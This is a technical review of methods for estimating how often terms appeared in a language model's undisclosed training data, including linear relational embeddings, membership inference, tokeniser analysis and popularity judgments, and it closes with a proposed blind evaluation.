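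The OLMo checkpoints could be used to test the adjustment without a second corpus. The amount of training text grows about fiftyfold between the checkpoint at 41 billion tokens and the end of training, and Merullo and colleagues already have counts and LREs for both points. They could fit the forest on the finished model, apply it to the early checkpoint, and compare the estimates with and without dividing by 50. A fiftyfold difference would be visible even with a tolerance of a factor of ten. If scores stop depending on the count far above the threshold, the adjustment should improve the estimates for the most common relations and worsen them for relations close to the threshold.

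## How far can such estimates be trusted for a model with undisclosed data?

For a model whose training data is undisclosed, a frequency estimate based on linearity can probably distinguish very common terms from very rare ones, but there is little reason to trust it for finer distinctions. When Merullo and colleagues fitted their regression on either OLMo or GPT-J and applied it to the other, between a third and a half of the estimated object counts were off by more than a factor of ten. They could measure these errors because they had the true counts for both models, which a user of a closed-data model lacks.

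### Closed weights and closed data

A developer can keep a model closed by withholding the weights and offering the model only through an interface, or by releasing the weights but withholding the training text. LREs are useful only in the second case, because fitting and testing them requires access to the model's hidden states and Jacobians.

Fitting LREs takes little compute once the model's weights are available. Rohweder and colleagues fitted them to seven models, including Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two Qwen models, all four released without their training data. The whole analysis takes about 35 hours on a single data-centre graphics card. Turning the scores into counts is the hard part.

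Some interfaces return the probabilities of tokens, which would supply the language-model inputs for the regression, but those inputs alone predicted object counts poorly.

### From a linearity score back to a count

Suppose a relation in a model with undisclosed data has a causality of about 0.9. This corresponds to roughly 1,100 co-occurrences if the model resembles GPT-J and 4,400 if it resembles OLMo-1B, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four even before counting other errors. Knowing the model's size doesn't help much, because the three known thresholds don't consistently fall as models get larger.

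Higher scores are even harder to interpret. In Merullo and colleagues' plots for OLMo, the co-occurrence axis runs to *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is 600 times OLMo-7B's threshold. Between the threshold and that point, average causality stays between 0.9 and 1. In a relation with 16 test subjects and one edit each, chance alone typically shifts a score of 0.95 by about 0.054. If causality rose by 0.03 for each tenfold increase in co-occurrences, from 0.92 at 10,000 to 0.98 at a million, that shift would change the estimated count by a factor of about 65. With 900 test subjects the factor would be less than two, but few relations in the dataset have that many.

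Someone estimating frequency also needs to know how likely a linear relation is to be common, whereas the thresholds describe how likely a common relation is to be linear. Suppose 90 percent of common relations and 25 percent of rare ones are linear. Among 40 common and 60 rare relations, 36 common and 15 rare ones are linear, so 71 percent of the linear relations are common. Among 20 common and 80 rare relations, 18 common and 20 rare ones are linear, so only 47 percent of the linear relations are common. The second set is probably closer to real use, since people don't need an LRE to tell them that a model's training data covered a topic as common as France.

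Relations with few possible answers are one likely source of rare but linear cases, since a small set of answers inflates the scores. Comparing a relation only with others that have a similar number of answers would be safer.

### Newer ways of training

Merullo and colleagues tested models from 2021 and 2024. Newer models often go through several training stages, learn partly from synthetic or repeated text, are trained to imitate a larger model's outputs (distillation), and receive extensive post-training to make them useful assistants. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of any of these practices on LREs. Some evidence exists on how they affect what a count means, but it concerns the probability a model assigns to a text, not how linearly it represents facts.

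Much of the evidence comes from one experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, inserting one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They compared the result with Ai2's own run, which was identical apart from the inserted text. In the main group of previously unseen documents, one exposure made each token about 2 percent more probable on average, relative to the document left out.

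Earlier exposures produced larger initial gains, but less of each gain lasted. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, falls to zero over this stage. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps initially gained 0.084 in log probability per token, but only 21 percent of that gain survived to the end. Documents inserted after step 20,000 gained 0.022, and 82 percent survived. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018. Counting exposures without regard to timing would have worked well here, but only because the two effects cancelled. With a different schedule, the same number of exposures could produce different final gains.

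Repetition seems to have a simpler effect, at least on probabilities, since the gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. A repeated passage should then count once for each time it appears in training, but outsiders can't work out that number without knowing how many passes the developer made over the data. The Pythia models, for example, were trained on about one and a half passes over their version of the Pile, so a count of 1,000 in the corpus means about 1,500 exposures. It is unknown whether repeated copies also count in full for linearity, but the experiments on invented biographies suggest they may not, since varied wording mattered there.

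Synthetic text often restates existing documents. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that this makes it unclear what counts as having been in the training data, because a paraphrase no longer matches the original string. Name counts are less affected, as long as the paraphrase keeps both names. But related text can affect a model even without an exact match. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, arXiv papers became more probable even when neither run had trained on them. These papers gained 0.042, which was more than the extra 0.023 for papers that had been inserted. A model's familiarity with a topic is therefore a poor guide to how often any one document appeared in its training data.

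There seems to be no evidence on whether such estimates hold for distilled models. A small model could inherit a linear relation from a larger one trained on thousands of relevant documents, even if its own training text contained few. In theory, models with identical predictions share certain linear properties, which makes this conceivable, but a distilled model only approximates its teacher. If this did happen, the estimate would partly describe the teacher's data.

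Post-training mostly preserves the average trace of a document but changes which documents have the strongest traces. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, and 89 percent of the average gain survived. For individual pairs, however, the correlation between the gains before and after was only 0.32. If linearity behaved similarly, estimates for a post-trained model could be about right on average but unreliable for any particular fact. If a developer has released the model from before post-training, that version is the better choice for making estimates.

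### Other evidence about hidden data

LREs are one of several ways to learn about undisclosed training data. The alternatives need different access and answer different questions:

| Method | Access needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| LREs with a regression | Full weights | How often a term appeared |
| Length of token vectors | Two matrices from the weights | How often a single token appeared |
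| Popularity judgments | Prompts only | Which names appeared more often |
| Tokeniser analysis | The tokeniser | Shares of languages, code and other sources |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and ideally a similar reference model | Whether a document or collection was included |

The simplest method is to ask the model. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked two OLMo 3 models which of two names was more popular. They used 400 names of each of five types, such as people and places, turned the answers into a ranking, and compared it with how often each name appears in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Both models had been post-trained, which evidently leaves much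 of this information in place. But Wikipedia page views, which require no model, had a correlation of 0.76 with the same counts.

All these figures are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary sample, because Mozafari and colleagues used only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common of 5,000 names for each type. A method that always told the two groups apart, but ordered the names within each group at random, would score 0.75. Within the common group, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the true counts, compared with 0.41 for page views. Within the rare group, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.10. The model's ranking therefore contains some information that page views lack, but not much for rare names, and it gives only the order of the names, not their counts.

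Page views also seem to reflect what models with undisclosed data are familiar with. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70, across 22 models, between page views and the probability that a model gives to a name on its own.

Researchers with a model's weights can examine the vectors that represent tokens at its input and output. Training changes a token's vector as the model encounters the token, and in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) used the vector's length to estimate exposure. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 spare vectors that no text can use, which show what an untrained vector looks like. Ordinary tokens, whose frequencies Zhang and colleagues estimated from public text, show how length changes with exposure. The researchers then placed the 256 tokens that each stand for a single byte on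 this scale. In all four models they studied, exactly 13 of the 256 had untrained input vectors, and these tokens represented the 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid text.

For the bytes used to spell out rare characters, the estimate for Qwen3.8-27B was within a factor of four of a separate estimate based on public text. For MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the two estimates agreed to within about 12 percent. Neither could be checked against the true counts, which are undisclosed, and the public-text estimate depends on an assumed mix of sources. Above a certain frequency, which differs between models, vector length no longer increases with token frequency. Most names also consist of several tokens, so the method can't count them directly. Its main advantage is that it calibrates each model against itself, which avoids the risk of transferring a regression from one model to another.

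An older method needs only the tokeniser, which some developers publish even when they withhold the model. A typical tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, so the order of the joins reflects what was common in its training text. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) took sample text from each language or source and solved for the mixture that best explains this order. In tests with known proportions, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five languages and about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages.

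They estimated that 39 percent of the text behind GPT-4o's tokeniser was not in English, and that 63 percent of the text behind GPT-3.5's was code. This approach is more direct than looking for relevant LREs when the question is, for example, whether a model trained on Java. But it describes the tokeniser's training text, which may differ from the model's. Llama 3 is an extreme case, because its developers copied the first 100,000 joins from GPT-3.5's tokeniser, and those joins reflect another company's choices.

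Membership inference, which tries to establish whether a given text was in the training data, has often looked more accurate than it was. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that compared old Wikipedia articles with new ones. A classifier that used only the words in each article, without consulting the model, found 94.7 percent of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the new ones. Wang and colleagues instead compared text that a model had been trained on before a given checkpoint with text from later in the same shuffled data. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six methods they tested did significantly better than chance.

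Banaei and colleagues did somewhat better because they had an almost identical model without the inserted documents, which no outsider would have. With a 1 percent false-positive rate, they could still identify only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had seen once. Collections were much easier to identify. With 13 matched pairs, they could show 80 percent of the time that the inserted documents had been part of training. But the matching is essential. When they compared 13 arXiv papers they had never inserted with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

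For LREs, averaging over many terms is probably also more accurate than relying on a single estimate, but it would not remove an error that affects the whole model, such as a wrong threshold.

### A fair test of the method

A convincing test would hide the true counts from the researchers estimating them. One team would fit the regression on several open-data models and estimate counts for another open-data model, while a second team held the true counts. The first team would have to choose the prompts, the layer and any adjustment for corpus size before seeing those counts.

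Enough open models now exist to attempt this. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted integers in four documented corpora and studied how nine models trained on them represent numbers. Chan and colleagues adapted Merullo and colleagues' counting program to add up the counts for variants of a name, such as "U.S.A." and "United States", and applied it to 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2 13B.

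The test should hold out whole corpora, not just models. GPT-J and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, so success on one after fitting on the other would reveal little about an unknown corpus. With four corpora, each could be held out in turn, along with every model trained on it. The held-out models should also differ in size and training recipe from those used for fitting. This would still give only four independent results, even if each covered many thousands of names.

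The choice of terms matters just as much. They should cover the whole range of frequencies within each relation, so that a method can't estimate well just by knowing the typical count for a country or a celebrity's mother. The most informative terms are those whose frequency doesn't match their fame. Suppose two names have equal page views, but one appears 100,000 times in the hidden corpus and the other 1,000 times, because the corpus contains an unusual amount of scientific text. LREs might give different estimates for the two names, whereas page views would give the same one.

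Page views should be the baseline to beat, with their conversion into counts fitted on the same models as the regression. Counts from a different public corpus would be a second, probably stronger baseline. Both would serve the same purpose as classifiers that ignore the model in membership inference. Suppose estimates from page views alone and from LREs alone are each within a factor of ten of the true count for 70 percent of terms. If combining them raises that to 85 percent, LREs contain information that page views don't, but if it reaches only 71 percent, LREs mostly measure fame, which page views measure with less work.

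Each estimate should also come with a range, such as one meant to contain the true count 80 percent of the time. If the ranges for a hidden corpus contained the true count only 50 percent of the time, users would know that the method was overconfident on unfamiliar data.

One way to check the estimates for a closed-data model is to test names that nobody used until after its release, because their true count in the training data is zero. Merullo and colleagues' regression can't return zero, but it should give very low estimates for such names. If it estimates counts in the thousands, its other estimates for that model deserve little trust.
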